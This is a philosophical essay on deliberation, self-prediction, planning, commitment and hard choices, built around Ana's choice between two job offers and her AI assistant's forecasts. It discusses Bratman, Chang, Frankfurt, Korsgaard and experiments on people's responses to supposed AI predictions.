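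Gertler, in *Rational Agency and the Struggle to Believe What Your Reasons Dictate*, extends the criticism to what she calls agentialism, the view that attitudes are truly our own only when they respond directly to our reasons. Her character Diane becomes convinced by philosophical arguments that nobody is morally responsible for anything. Then she sees an oil executive leave his car and scratches the paint with her keys, thinking he deserves it. She takes up meditation to quieten these reactions and eventually stops blaming people. An agentialist would say that Diane has merely controlled her belief from outside. Gertler argues that the belief is as much Diane's own as any other, because she changed it out of a commitment to following the evidence.

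Moran also wrote that deliberating is pointless for someone who is unsure whether it will determine what he does. In response, Gertler gives the example of a heavy drinker who is considering whether to stop. The drinker knows that if he concludes he should, he may have to struggle even to form the intention. It can still make sense for him to deliberate, as long as doing so makes him more likely to do what is best.

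These criticisms seem right, and if they are, forecasts are more useful to Ana than Moran's contrast suggests. If the assistant predicts that she will lose her nerve in August, she can ask a friend now to hold her to her decision. But Farebrother and Diane had each reached a conclusion before they started managing themselves, and knowing their own weaknesses helped them live up to it. A forecast can help Ana in the same way once she has a view about which post to take.

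### Deliberating with a probability in mind

Some philosophers go further and argue that while Ana is deciding, she shouldn't assign any probability to her own choice. Wolfgang Spohn wrote in 1977 that probably anyone would find it "absurd" to have such probabilities for things under one's control. His main argument is that a person doesn't need them to decide. To compare the two posts, Ana needs to know how likely her research is to succeed if she goes abroad and how much she would value success, but not how likely she is to go.

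Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, adds an argument about betting. Suppose a diner prefers soup to salad, and a friend offers her a ticket that pays £10 if she orders the soup. She can order it, so she should be willing to pay any price up to £10. For an ordinary event such as rain, the highest price she would pay for such a ticket measures how likely she thinks the event is. If we read her price for the soup ticket in the same way, she is certain that she will order soup. Salad is then no longer a serious possibility for her, and she has no alternatives left for a theory of rational choice to compare. Levi says that the probabilities a person assigns to her own options are a "useless epiphenomenon" as far as deliberation is concerned, though he doesn't say that a person who assigns them is incoherent.

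In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the link between probabilities and betting prices. He is very confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for doing so, he would probably lie awake, so the bet would change the probability it was supposed to measure. He also notes that someone can be certain of choosing rationally without yet knowing which option is rational.

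Hájek's examples are persuasive evidence that people can assign probabilities to their own choices while deliberating. Someone is choosing between two university jobs when one dean raises the salary by $10,000. She hasn't finished deliberating, but she would naturally think she has become more likely to accept that offer. People's probabilities for their own acts are also tied to their probabilities for other things. If Ana is sure that her father will be upset if and only if she goes abroad, she can't say how likely he is to be upset without implying how likely she is to go. And people normally adopt the probabilities of an expert they trust. It would be strange if Ana could accept the assistant's 95% forecast when she heard it on Thursday evening, had to drop it while she deliberated, and could accept it again when she stopped.

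Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions*, also defends such beliefs, for a different reason. He agrees that they play no part in justifying an act, but thinks we need them to explain how deciding causes it. On his view, a person's beliefs about her own decisions are self-fulfilling. Liu and Price reply that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words, because Joyce counts as beliefs some states that others would call intentions. They also highlight Joyce's principle that a rational person may legitimately ignore, while deliberating, any evidence about what she is likely to do.

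That principle captures what is right in Spohn's and Levi's position. Ana can believe the forecast and use it to guess how her father will feel or whether she will need a removal van, but she doesn't have to count it as a reason to go.

### When the forecast changes the choice

So far the forecast has been a number that Ana can take or leave. But hearing it may affect what she does, and an accurate forecaster would have to allow for that. Let f(p) be the chance that Ana takes the research post after the assistant announces that the chance is p. The announcement is accurate only if

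f(p) = p

The table shows how three versions of Ana might respond. The contrarian dislikes being predictable, so she takes the post if the assistant announces a probability below 0.5 and turns it down otherwise. The follower tends to go along with what she hears, so her chance of taking the post is 0.1 after an announcement below 0.5 and 0.9 otherwise. The third Ana is only mildly contrary, with f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p.

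| Announced chance | Contrarian's actual chance | Follower's actual chance | Mildly contrary Ana's actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

For the mildly contrary Ana, 0.6 is the only accurate announcement. At least one accurate announcement exists whenever f has no jumps. The actual chance can't be below 0 when the assistant announces 0, or above 1 when it announces 1, so the announced and actual chances must be equal at 0, at 1 or somewhere in between.

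The contrarian's chance jumps at 0.5, and no announcement is accurate for her. This isn't because the assistant knows too little. It may know exactly what she would do after hearing each number. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* suggests that a free person's action can't always be predicted, even with full information about her and no randomness in how she decides.<br>

The contrarian doesn't support the general claim in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), though, because the difficulty lies in telling her the forecast. If the assistant kept quiet, it could still predict her perfectly. It could write its forecast down, seal it in an envelope and open it on Saturday. Her choice wouldn't depend on the number inside, so the assistant could write the right one.

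Either 0.1 or 0.9 would be accurate if the assistant announced it to the follower, so by choosing which to announce, the assistant effectively picks the likely outcome. You couldn't tell this from its record, because it would be perfectly calibrated either way. If it announced 0.9 to a thousand followers, about 900 would take the post, and if it announced 0.1, about 100 would. The 95% record that makes Ana trust her assistant is therefore weaker evidence than it looks if the people in it heard their forecasts before choosing.

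If the follower understands her own situation, she can't use the forecast to find out what she will do either. In a puzzle that Baker credits to Langton, God tells you that tomorrow's weather, rainy or dry, will match whichever you believe. You have no evidence for either belief until you have adopted one. Langton was criticizing Velleman's theory, but Baker admits that his own view faces a similar problem, since someone who knows that her desires are unsettled has no good evidence about which is strongest. He answers that people sometimes irrationally form the belief anyway and are more decisive as a result. Ana would do better to stop asking what she will do and compare the jobs.

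### An AI predictor that predicted nothing

People seem to change their choices when they think an AI has predicted them. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) ran four experiments with 1,305 people, based on a thought experiment called Newcomb's problem. In the basic version, Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted she would take both. Participants knew that the contents were already fixed, but not what the AI had predicted. Whatever Box B held, taking both boxes paid $1 more. But someone who thinks the AI foresaw her choice may expect to get $3 if she takes only Box B and $1 if she takes both.

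No AI predicted anything in these experiments. In the first, the researchers programmed the supposed predictor to give the same answer for everyone. Even so, 41% of people took only Box B when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when they thought a random wheel had filled the box. In the second experiment, the figures were 42% to 45% with the supposed AI prediction and 15.3% without it. Across both experiments, the supposed prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the guaranteed dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70).

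Naito and Shirado think the AI led people to treat their own choice as evidence of what was in the box. That may be part of the explanation, but people's estimates of the AI's accuracy don't fully support it. If the AI is equally accurate about both choices, taking only Box B has the higher expected payoff when the AI's accuracy is above two-thirds. In the second experiment, people put it at about 62% on average, and those who took only Box B gave similar estimates to those who took both boxes. People who liked taking risks were also more likely to take only Box B, so some may have wanted to gamble.

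Predictions by human experts have this effect too, not just those by AI. In the third experiment, 303 people read stories about choices such as whether to accept a second job interview. In that story, they had already interviewed with one company, which would make an offer only if it had predicted that they wouldn't interview elsewhere. Its decision was already final when a second company invited them to interview. Across three such stories, people gave up the extra option 10.6% of the time when nobody had made a prediction, 26.7% when an AI had, and 36.6% when a human expert had.

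These people didn't know what the prediction was, so a forecast may still affect someone who knows it exists, even if its content is kept secret. Ana has less reason to be affected, because neither employer's offer depends on what her assistant predicted.

In the last experiment, 201 people played five rounds and learned the AI's prediction after each one. The AI always predicted one box for half of them and both boxes for the other half. The share of predictions that matched people's choices still rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, because people adapted their choices. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Most of the rise came from the group for whom the AI always predicted both boxes. Anyone in that group who took only Box B found it empty, which gave them an ordinary reason to take both next time, whatever they thought of the AI. Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy stayed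 at about 58% throughout, but an observer who saw only the rising match rate could have concluded that the AI was getting better at predicting them.

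## What does deciding add to wanting?

Suppose Ana compares the jobs and on Friday decides to take the research post and move abroad in September. Her desire to go may be no stronger than it was an hour earlier, and she may not even think going is better. The philosopher Donald Davidson once treated an intention as an unconditional judgement that an act is desirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) reports Michael Bratman's objection that people can choose even when they know neither option is best. If so, Ana's decision need not reflect or create a preference for going, though in Bratman's theory it does give her a plan.

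### What Ana's plan does

People are what Bratman calls planning agents (*A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, 2017). They can decide now what they will do later, and the plan guides their thought and action in the meantime. On Thursday, Ana had not decided whether to move. On Friday, she decided to move in September. She can now treat the move as settled and give notice on her flat, and her sister can book a visit.

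The question also tends to stay settled. Someone who has adopted a plan needs a special reason to reconsider it. If a friendly card arrives from the hospital in June, Ana won't normally compare the two posts again, though she should if the institute loses its funding. Bratman first defended this resistance on the grounds that human minds are limited and can't reconsider everything all the time. In an example from Millgram's review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a collection of Bratman's essays, Timna plans to study for two hours and so doesn't need to think about films or the gym.

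Ana's plan is far from complete, because it doesn't yet cover a visa, a flat or her furniture. Now that she intends to move, she has to find the means in time. When she only wanted to move, she could ignore visas without being irrational. As Bratman (2016) observes, people often desire an end without desiring the means, and desire things they can't have together.

Intentions have to be more consistent with one another than desires do. If a friend offers Ana a room at home on condition that she lives there until Christmas, she can't accept while she still intends to move in September. She doesn't need to weigh the room's merits, because her plan already rules it out.

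Ana could sensibly have applied for both posts, knowing that she couldn't take both, which complicates this demand for consistency. Bratman would say that she intended to try for each post without intending to get either. Hugh McCann objected that this adds to the kinds of intention-like state, and some philosophers prefer to say that the demand has exceptions.

### Why a decision is not simply a new reason

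In 1987, Bratman rejected the explanation that deciding to go gives Ana a new reason to go. Suppose a man is considering revenge on a colleague who insulted him. His reasons for revenge have a weight of 4 and his reasons against it have a weight of 5, but he decides on revenge anyway. If his decision added a reason with a weight of 2, his reasons for revenge would outweigh his reasons against it by 6 to 5, and he ought to go ahead. He would have justified a bad act just by deciding to do it. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, after the idea of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps.

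The objection applies even when a decision involves no wickedness or weakness. *One dogma of philosophy of action* (Smith, 2015) discusses an example of John Broome's in which you decide to visit Paris because you have slightly miscalculated your reasons. You discover the error before spending anything on the trip. Surely you should change your mind, but if your decision counted as a reason to go, it might be enough to make going the right choice.

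Treating an intention as a reason would also make it too weak in one respect. If it were only one consideration among many, the nuisance of filling in visa forms might outweigh it. Ana could then rationally intend to move, know that she needed a visa, and never intend to get one. Bratman thinks that combination is irrational however tedious the forms are.

He therefore adopts an idea of Broome's and states the requirement as a ban on a combination of attitudes. It is irrational to

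intend E, believe that intending M is necessary for E, and not intend M.

Here E is an end, such as moving abroad, and M is a means, such as getting a visa. Ana can satisfy the requirement either by intending to get the visa or by giving up the move. Likewise, the man bent on revenge must either intend the necessary means or drop his plan. The requirement doesn't favour keeping the plan, so his decision has changed what he can rationally do next without giving him any basic reason for revenge.

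Decisions can still create reasons indirectly. If Ana decides to move abroad and ships her furniture there, she then has a reason to go because her furniture is there. Bratman calls this a snowball effect.

Smith thinks philosophers have concluded too much from the standard examples. Someone who acts against his own best judgement or has miscalculated has a defective intention, and defective intentions don't show that no intention is a reason. Even if the Paris traveller's intention counted for something, discovering a mistake could give him a stronger reason to think again, which would explain why he should change his mind. Smith also notes that some attitudes, such as loving someone, do seem to give people reasons. He doesn't claim to have shown that intentions are reasons.

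Piller (2013), in *The Bootstrapping Objection*, argues that every version of the objection fails. Brunero, in *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*, defends a new version that also targets the view that intentions make a difference only when a person has sufficient reason for each of several options. He attributes that view to T. M. Scanlon and to Chang, whose theory of commitment lets the will create reasons. The revenge case seems to rule out the idea that every decision creates a reason, but it is less relevant to Ana, who has deliberated well between two good jobs.

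### Keeping to a plan

Coherence at each moment wouldn't stop Ana from changing her plan every week. The philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight with the Free French. Bratman imagines that the young man decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight, although he still thinks the two options can't be compared. He acts on something he values each time, in a pattern Bratman calls shuffling.

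The limits of human minds don't fully explain what is wrong with abandoning a plan. If reconsidering would improve a particular choice, refusing to reconsider looks like worshipping the plan. Bratman's *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) therefore treats the practical benefits of planning as only part of the explanation, and self-governance as the rest. To govern herself at a given moment, a person must act from a coherent standpoint made up of her concerns, plans and policies. Self-governance over time also requires her intentions at different times to be connected.

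Bratman compares these connections with the way people act together. When people share a project, each intends it to succeed partly through the others' intentions, and intends their detailed plans to fit together. Similarly, Ana expects in May that in August she will still intend to move and will fill in the details. In August, she continues from what she arranged in May. Her earlier self can influence her later self but not the reverse, as with generations of builders working on one cathedral. Bratman connects this to John Locke's idea that psychological continuity makes someone the same person over time. Locke stressed memory, but an intention that a person forms, keeps and carries out also links her earlier and later selves.

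People can still change their minds after deciding. If Ana learned something that gave her conclusive reason to stay, keeping to her plan would be mere stubbornness. She could also change part of a plan and keep the rest, like a law student who switches from criminal law to tort law.

Temptation is a harder case. Suppose that Ana loses her nerve in August and now judges that staying would be better, though she knows that by October she would regret having stayed. Richard Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) describes a resolution as an intention formed partly to withstand later inclinations against it. Holton thinks that people show willpower by refusing to reconsider their resolutions, and weakness of will by revising them too readily. Ana could therefore show weakness of will by staying without acting against her judgement, which has changed along with her inclinations. On Holton's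 view, she can rationally refuse to reopen the question.

Bratman agrees that this is often sensible, but says that people often do reconsider, and sometimes hold firm even then. He suggests that they care about governing their own lives over time. If Ana cares about this enough, her standpoint in August can shift back towards going, and her judgement may follow. Other concerns may outweigh this one. It also won't always break a tie, because two options that can't be compared may remain so after one improves a little.

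But if keeping to plans matters to people, they might have to keep to absurd ones. In a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next day. The toxin would make you ill for a day or two. You get the money before the time comes to drink, and you keep it even if you don't drink. Bratman replies that people would later regret drinking the toxin, whereas someone who resists temptation would have regretted giving in.

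Hinchman (2016), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, argues that expected regret is the wrong test of whether to keep to a plan. If you were about to join a cult that would make you hate your parents, you might plan to spend a loving week with them first. You would expect to regret that week for the rest of your life, but that would be no reason to cancel it. Hinchman's test is whether you can project a future in which your trust in your earlier intention still makes sense to you, and this may not be the future you expect. If he is right, even a perfect forecast of Ana's regrets wouldn't settle whether she should keep to her plan.

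Millgram doubts that most people care much about self-governance. Many long for passions that sweep them away, and they have children or take jobs that leave them little control over their time. He also points out that a battalion commander acting on orders has to plan as coherently as someone who runs her own life, so the explanation of why incoherence is irrational should be the same for both. These objections are serious if self-governance is supposed to explain why everyone must plan coherently. They are weaker against a claim about people who care about running their own lives, and Bratman at one point limits his discussion to such people.

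### Deciding how much things count

A person's standpoint includes policies about how much weight to give different considerations. Bratman thinks people need these policies because their judgements about what is valuable often don't determine the weights. Ana is sure that scientific work and closeness to her parents both matter, but this doesn't settle how much each should count.

Suppose she scores the research post 9 for science and 3 for closeness, and the hospital post 4 for science and 9 for closeness. If science gets a weight of w and closeness gets the rest, the totals are

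research post: 9w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 6w

hospital post: 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w

The research post scores higher than the hospital when w, the weight on science, is above about 0.55. If Ana's value judgements rule out only weights below 0.4 and above 0.7, they don't settle which post she prefers. Suppose she adopts a policy of giving science a weight of 0.6 for the next few years. The research post then scores 6.6 and the hospital 6. Her policy and her scores for each job both help make it true that she prefers the research post.

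This is a constitutive view of some preferences. It resembles Nozick's suggestion that people assign weights while deciding, but a policy also covers later choices. If a hospital nearer the institute offers Ana a job next year, she already has a weight to apply. The evidential view still fits many other preferences. Ana didn't decide that closeness to her parents matters to her, and she needed no policy to prefer either post to unemployment.

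Bratman also claims that such policies determine what a person really stands for. They last for years and organise her other plans, so they help to make her the same person over time. He concludes that when they support a desire, she endorses it. Millgram (2013) replies in *Segmented Agency* that what holds a person together needn't represent what she stands for, just as a book's cover holds it together but needn't show what is in it. Someone might also spend years refining a fantasy about how he would give away a fortune, without those imaginary policies showing where he stands.

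Millgram also asks how anyone can take such a policy seriously. People need a policy when their reasons run out, so they seem to adopt a particular one mainly because they need some policy or other. He compares them to professors whose university's honour code requires them to act as if a student hasn't cheated, even when they are sure he has. Ana's case seems different, because she isn't pretending that science and her parents matter, and only their exact weights are up to her.

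Millgram's most troubling example is a Jewish philosophy professor in 1930s Germany whose policies were to follow his old supervisor's advice, ignore outlandish rumours and keep politics out of career decisions. These served him well until the world changed in a way he couldn't have planned for. Millgram concludes that people need some way to recognise that their policies were wrong all along, and that plans and policies are at most half of what makes someone an agent. Ana may need the same ability if she finds after a year abroad that 0.6 was a mistake. Her preference would then have depended on a policy that was itself open to criticism.

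### Whether decisions make the person

In a 1971 paper, Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug but also wants that desire not to move him to act. Having the second desire may not be enough to show that the addict himself sides with it, because it is just another desire. If it needs a third to endorse it, there is no obvious place to stop.

In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt answered that a person can end the regress by making a decision. He compared this to checking a sum, where someone can reasonably stop once he is confident that further checks would give the same answer. When a person decides without reservation to stand behind a desire, he makes it fully his own, and to that extent he constitutes himself.

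Frankfurt distinguished ranking a desire lower from rejecting it. If you prefer a concert to a film and the concert is sold out, you may go to the film. But if a man wants to congratulate an acquaintance and rejects a spiteful wish to hurt him, he won't hurt him just because he can't congratulate him. In deciding, Ana ranks her wish to live near her parents below something else without rejecting it, so she could still happily take the hospital job if the research post fell through.

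Frankfurt later relied less on decision and more on being satisfied with one's desires, meaning having no inclination to change them. A person could be satisfied in this way without having decided anything. *Desires... and Beliefs... of One's Own* raises another problem for the general approach. Higher-level approval is meant to explain what makes a desire someone's own, but it doesn't explain what makes a belief someone's own.

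In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Christine Korsgaard argues that people become unified agents by choosing on principles they can endorse. A person who notices an impulse can ask whether to act on it. If they always gave way to the strongest impulse, there would be no difference between their acting and the impulse moving them. For an act to be theirs, it has to come from them as a whole, and they achieve that unity by acting on a principle that also applies beyond the present moment. Korsgaard borrows Plato's comparison of a person to a city. A city acts through its constitution, so a riot by some of its citizens is not an act of the city.

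Ana might choose on the principle that she will put her work first while her parents are well. She could also use this principle to decide what to do if her father fell ill. On Korsgaard's view, Ana makes herself into someone with a standpoint as she chooses, and her choices don't merely reveal a self that was already complete. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) rejects this view's claim about principles and argues that a person can commit herself without identifying with one.

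David Enoch asked in 2006 why anyone should care about being an agent in Korsgaard's sense. He imagined a "shmagent", who does something very similar to acting but doesn't aim to constitute himself. Telling him that he isn't an agent gives him no reason to become one. Similarly, if you move chess pieces around without trying to checkmate anyone, you may not be playing chess, but you may have no reason to play it. Defenders of Korsgaard's approach, such as Luca Ferrero, reply that people can't opt out of agency the way they can opt out of chess, because asking for a reason is already an exercise of agency. Enoch answers that being unable to leave a game doesn't give you a reason to care about winning it.

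Korsgaard could be right about how people become unified even if Enoch is right that this gives them no reason to pursue unity. But to conclude that Ana *ought* to make her own decisions, we need a further argument that this kind of unity is worth having.

### Plans that someone else foresees or writes

Suppose the assistant knows for certain on Monday that Ana will decide on Friday to move abroad. Until she decides, she has no plan to move, so she can ignore visas and still consider the room at home without being incoherent. The assistant could fill in the forms early, but it would be preparing for a decision she hasn't made yet.

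If Ana believes the forecast, that belief can guide some of her choices, as a plan would. She may put off her friend because she expects to be abroad by Christmas. But if she has no visa in August and isn't trying to get one, a forecaster need only revise the forecast. If Ana intends to go, she should apply for a visa or give up the plan.

This gap would be narrower if intentions were predictions, as Velleman thinks. Bratman objects that people can be wrong about their own intentions. Ana might intend to move and mistakenly believe that she also intends to get a visa. Her beliefs about what she will do would be consistent, but her plan would still lack a necessary step.

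Suppose instead that the assistant proposes a plan for Ana to accept the post, fly on 3 September and visit her parents every six weeks. Once she adopts this plan, it settles the question and rules out the room at home just as well as one she wrote herself. People don't usually invent all their policies either. As Millgram notes, children pick up many of them from parents, friends and television. The assistant has saved Ana the work of planning, but she still had to decide to adopt the plan.

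Who decides how much weight each consideration gets may matter more than who writes the plan. To choose between a flat near the institute and one near the airport, Ana needs to know how much weight to give her visits home, and she could ask the assistant every time. She might then plan very competently, like Millgram's commander, but on Bratman's account she would not be governing herself unless she had made those weights part of her own standpoint.

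According to Millgram, Ferrero thinks people keep to their decisions because they in effect delegate the choice to their earlier selves, confident that those selves decided as they would decide now. An assistant that predicted Ana perfectly would deserve the same confidence, so she might seem to have as much reason to follow its plan as her own earlier decision. Millgram replies, following Thomas Nagel, that someone who needs a reason to heed her past self is only a series of separate selves. On his view, Ana can start packing on Saturday without checking whether she judged well on Friday, but she would need some reason to trust the assistant's plan, at least until she had adopted it.

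The assistant could also hold a plan that Ana never adopts. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) turned Bratman's account of what intentions do into formal specifications for artificial agents, including rules for when an agent may drop a goal. An assistant built this way could keep the goal of getting Ana abroad by September, work out how to achieve it, and reject any booking that clashed with it. Ana could still agree to live at home until Christmas without contradicting any intention of her own.

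## Can a decision create a reason to prefer one option?

Bratman denied that deciding to move gives Ana a new reason to move. Ruth Chang agrees that an ordinary decision can't do this. But she thinks that some options compare in an unusual way, and that a person choosing between them can create a reason for one by committing to it. Someone could accept her account of how options compare and still doubt that committing to an option creates a reason for it.

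### A small pay rise

In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang calls a choice hard when each option is better in some ways that matter and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. Ana's choice fits this description. The research post is better for her science, and the hospital is better for her family life. After much thought, she judges that neither is the better career for her.

Chang's small-improvement argument is meant to show that the two posts are not equally good. Suppose the institute abroad raises its offer by £500 a year.

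1. The research post is neither better nor worse than the hospital post.
2. The research post with the extra £500 is better than the research post without it.
3. The research post with the extra £500 is still not better than the hospital post.
4. So the two original posts were not equally good.

If the posts were equally good, any improvement to one would make it the better job, just as gluing a millimetre of wood to one of two equally long planks makes that plank longer. But Ana is as torn after the rise as she was before it.

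Chang concludes that the posts are on a par, meaning that Ana can compare them although neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang thinks this sounds odd only because we expect values to behave like lengths. Lemon sorbet and mud differ greatly in tastiness, and the difference favours the sorbet. Lemon sorbet and apple pie also differ in tastiness, since one is tart and cold and the other sweet and warm, but this difference favours neither. Options on a par are very different in kind but roughly as good as each other, like two very different essays that both deserve a B.

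| How two options compare | Does the difference favour one? | Size of the difference | What a person can do, according to Chang |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is better | Yes | Above zero | Choose the better one |
| Equally good | No | Zero | Pick either, for example by tossing a coin |
| On a par | No | Above zero | Commit to one, or drift into one |
| Incomparable | There is no difference to assess | None | Take one without guidance from reason |

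### Other explanations of a hard choice

Perhaps one post is better and Ana doesn't know which. A £500 rise wouldn't help her then, because her estimate of how the posts compare could easily be wrong by more than that. Chang replies with choices in which ignorance seems unlikely. If you taste the sorbet and the pie, you can normally tell which tastes better to you. You may still find that neither does, even with a dollop of cream on the pie. So a choice can be hard without ignorance, but ignorance may still be what makes Ana's hard, since she has never done either job. Chang answers that people need only be certain enough for practical purposes, like someone who is sure enough that she turned off the kitchen lights. Chang accepts that this is harder to achieve when more is at stake.

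Another explanation, which Chang associates with John Broome, is vagueness. There may be no definite answer to whether the research post is better, just as there may be none to whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Suppose we apply a weight to Ana's earlier scores for science and closeness, where any weight on science from 0.4 to 0.7 is acceptable and no single weight is the correct one. At 0.4 the hospital wins by 7 to 5.4, and at 0.7 the research post wins by 7.2 to 5.5. If the pay rise adds 0.1 to the research post, neither result changes, so Ana would stay torn and we wouldn't need parity to explain why. Chang's argument requires the claim that the research post is better to be false, but on this account the claim is neither true nor false.

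Chang objects that if it were indeterminate what Ana should do, she could rationally settle the matter any way she liked, and the choice would no longer be hard. This objection is weak because Chang also thinks people can rationally drift into a career by taking the path of least resistance. If drifting is acceptable when options are on a par, it isn't clear why an arbitrary choice would be worse when the comparison is vague. The small-improvement argument is good evidence that the posts are not equal, but much weaker evidence that they are on a par.

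Joseph Raz holds that options like these are incomparable, which is a stronger claim than saying they have no common unit of measurement. No unit measures both a slice of pie and a lifetime's achievement, but the achievement obviously contributes more to a good life. Chang mainly objects that people facing hard choices sometimes rationally conclude that they have most reason to take one option, and she doesn't see how they could if the options were incomparable. She explains their conclusion by saying that they have created a reason.

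### Committing and drifting

Voluntarists hold that reasons come from the will. Chang calls her view hybrid voluntarism because she thinks only some do. "Given" reasons, such as a parent's illness, don't depend on what Ana wills. Her given reasons "run out" when they don't fully determine what she has most reason to do. She can then create a "will-based" reason by committing herself to some feature of an option, such as the chance to do original research, and willing it to count as a reason for her. As a result, she may have most reason to take the research post.

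In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, Chang argues that one fact can provide two reasons if they have different sources, as an apple can exert both a gravitational and an electromagnetic force. This replies to the objection that Chang seems to count original research twice, since it was already a reason to go.

Chang compares willing a reason to inventing a word. A lecturer can stipulate that "glig" means "clearly written, interesting, and insightful", and from then on it has that meaning for her. The comparison clarifies Chang's view but does little to support it, because many philosophers doubt that anyone can make something a reason by willing it, while almost everyone accepts that people can give words meanings.

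Personal relationships provide better support for the idea that a decision can create a reason. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang (2013) imagines that you are casually dating Harry when he turns out to need a kidney. You may have no special reason to give him yours, but if you commit to him, you may acquire one. A promise can't explain this, because you could commit to Harry without his knowing. Affection doesn't seem to explain it either, since an unhappy wife can remain committed to her husband without wanting to be with him. Her reasons could still come from their shared history or his reliance on her, so Chang's case is strongest when the commitment is new and nobody else knows about it.

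Ana could instead take the hospital job because it is easiest or because it will please her mother, without putting herself behind either consideration. Chang calls this drifting, and says law schools are full of people who have done it. A drifter chooses intentionally, and she isn't being irrational, because her given reasons don't favour the other option. But if one Ana commits to the research post and another drifts into it, only the first gains a further reason to take it, even if they sign identical contracts. On Chang's view, then, making a decision isn't enough to create a reason.

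The new reason is also supposed to apply only to the person who commits. Chang argues that if people could will reasons for one another, Ana could will that research is a reason for her to go while her sister willed that it isn't, and both would have to be right. This shows that Ana and her sister can't both have the power to settle Ana's reasons, but it doesn't show that Ana is the one who has it. A better explanation is that committing means putting *yourself* behind something, which nobody else can do for you, so the assistant couldn't commit for Ana either.

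### Raz and Sartre

Raz also gives the will a role when reasons don't settle a choice, but he doesn't think it creates reasons. On his view, reasons make some options eligible, and a person then chooses among those. In his example, someone can have a pear or a banana, which are incomparable, and she wants the pear. Raz doesn't count her wanting it as a reason in comparing the fruits, but he thinks it can make her choice rational.

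Chang objects that if the desire was relevant to the choice, it should have counted when the person compared the fruits, and Raz is counting it a second time. If it wasn't relevant, Raz has replaced the original choice with a different one. Raz could reply that a choice is rational as long as there is some reason for it and no stronger reason against it. Ana could then rationally take the research post without having more reason to take it than the hospital post.

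Chang and Raz therefore disagree about whether Ana could come to have *most* reason to go. Many people feel, after a hard choice, that they had most reason to choose as they did. This is weak evidence for Chang, because choosing an option tends to make people like it a little more, so they might feel this way even if Raz were right.

Sartre gave the will a much larger role. As Chang interprets Sartre, the young man torn between staying with his mother and joining the Free French had no reason to do either before he chose. Chang and Raz would both say that, whatever he wills, he has a reason to stay because his mother needs him, having already lost a son to the war, and a reason to leave because he could fight the Nazis. This makes better sense of his distress, since he would have little to agonise over if he had no reasons either way. It also limits the reasons he can create by choosing.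 On Chang's view, if the two options were on a par, he could give himself most reason to take one by committing to it, but he couldn't give himself most reason to abandon both and go on holiday.

### Bootstrapping and arbitrariness

The man who decides on revenge, with reasons of weight 4 for it and 5 against, is a problem for anyone who thinks deciding creates reasons. Chang can say that merely intending revenge gives him no reason for it. But he might commit to revenge instead, so she also limits what commitments can do. When given reasons favour one option, no commitment can give a person most reason to choose the other or make the two equally good. At most, it can narrow the gap. So we can't add 2 to the man's 4 and conclude he should take revenge.

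Chang applies the same limit to a Mafioso who wills a reason to shoot his rival in the kneecaps. She accepts that he may then have more reason to shoot than before, but he still has most reason not to.

This limit handles the case of revenge, but it has an odd consequence for Ana. Suppose the hospital keeps raising its offer until its post is just better than the research post. Just before the last rise, Ana could have given herself most reason to go abroad by committing to research, but just after it, no commitment could do this, however deep. Chang compares given reasons to a wall that we have to move around. She could add that the wall has a blurred edge, but we would still need to know why such a small change should stop a strong commitment from giving Ana most reason to go.

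Chang's limit also doesn't settle which post Ana should commit to when the posts are on a par. On Chang's account in *Grounding practical normativity* (2013), Ana may have reasons to commit instead of tossing a coin, such as wanting control over her life, but no reason guides which consideration she wills to be a reason. Two exact copies of Ana could therefore commit to different posts without either making a mistake.

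People can also choose from a wide range of features to commit to. Chang says that someone deciding whether to become a trapeze artist could commit to the secret delight of wearing sequins, or even to the profits of Korean companies that make trapeze rope. Ana could presumably give herself most reason to emigrate by committing to the institute's canteen. Schaab (2019), in *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, gives a crueler example. Jane is choosing between banking and painting, and commits to the fact that a banker can disappoint poor people who apply for loans. Her given reasons don't rule out banking, so Chang's limit allows her to settle the choice on this basis.

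Carlsmith couldn't say how choosing which of one's possible selves to trust differs from picking at random. Chang can partly answer him. A coin toss doesn't change Ana's reasons, whereas a commitment gives her something to stand for, which may also affect her later choices. But nothing guides her towards making that commitment.

This also makes it hard to see what Ana is doing if she keeps agonising after her given reasons have run out. Chang says she is deliberating about which reasons to create, but reasons can't guide that deliberation. Perhaps Ana is finding out which post she can sincerely stand behind. If so, she is partly discovering something about herself, as the evidential view suggests.

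### Undoing a commitment

Chang thinks that Ana can end a commitment at will, even a moment after making it. The will-based reason disappears when she withdraws her will. If Ana has rented a flat and the institute is relying on her, she will still have reasons to go or to make amends, but these come from what she did after committing.

Schaab argues that this makes it doubtful whether the commitment gave Ana a reason, because a genuine reason is something she could fail to act on. Suppose she commits to going abroad and then decides in August to stay. If deciding to stay ends the commitment, she can't have failed to live up to it. She may have let the institute down, but that isn't the same as failing to keep her commitment. In Schaab's view, Chang hasn't shown that a commitment is more than psychological pressure.

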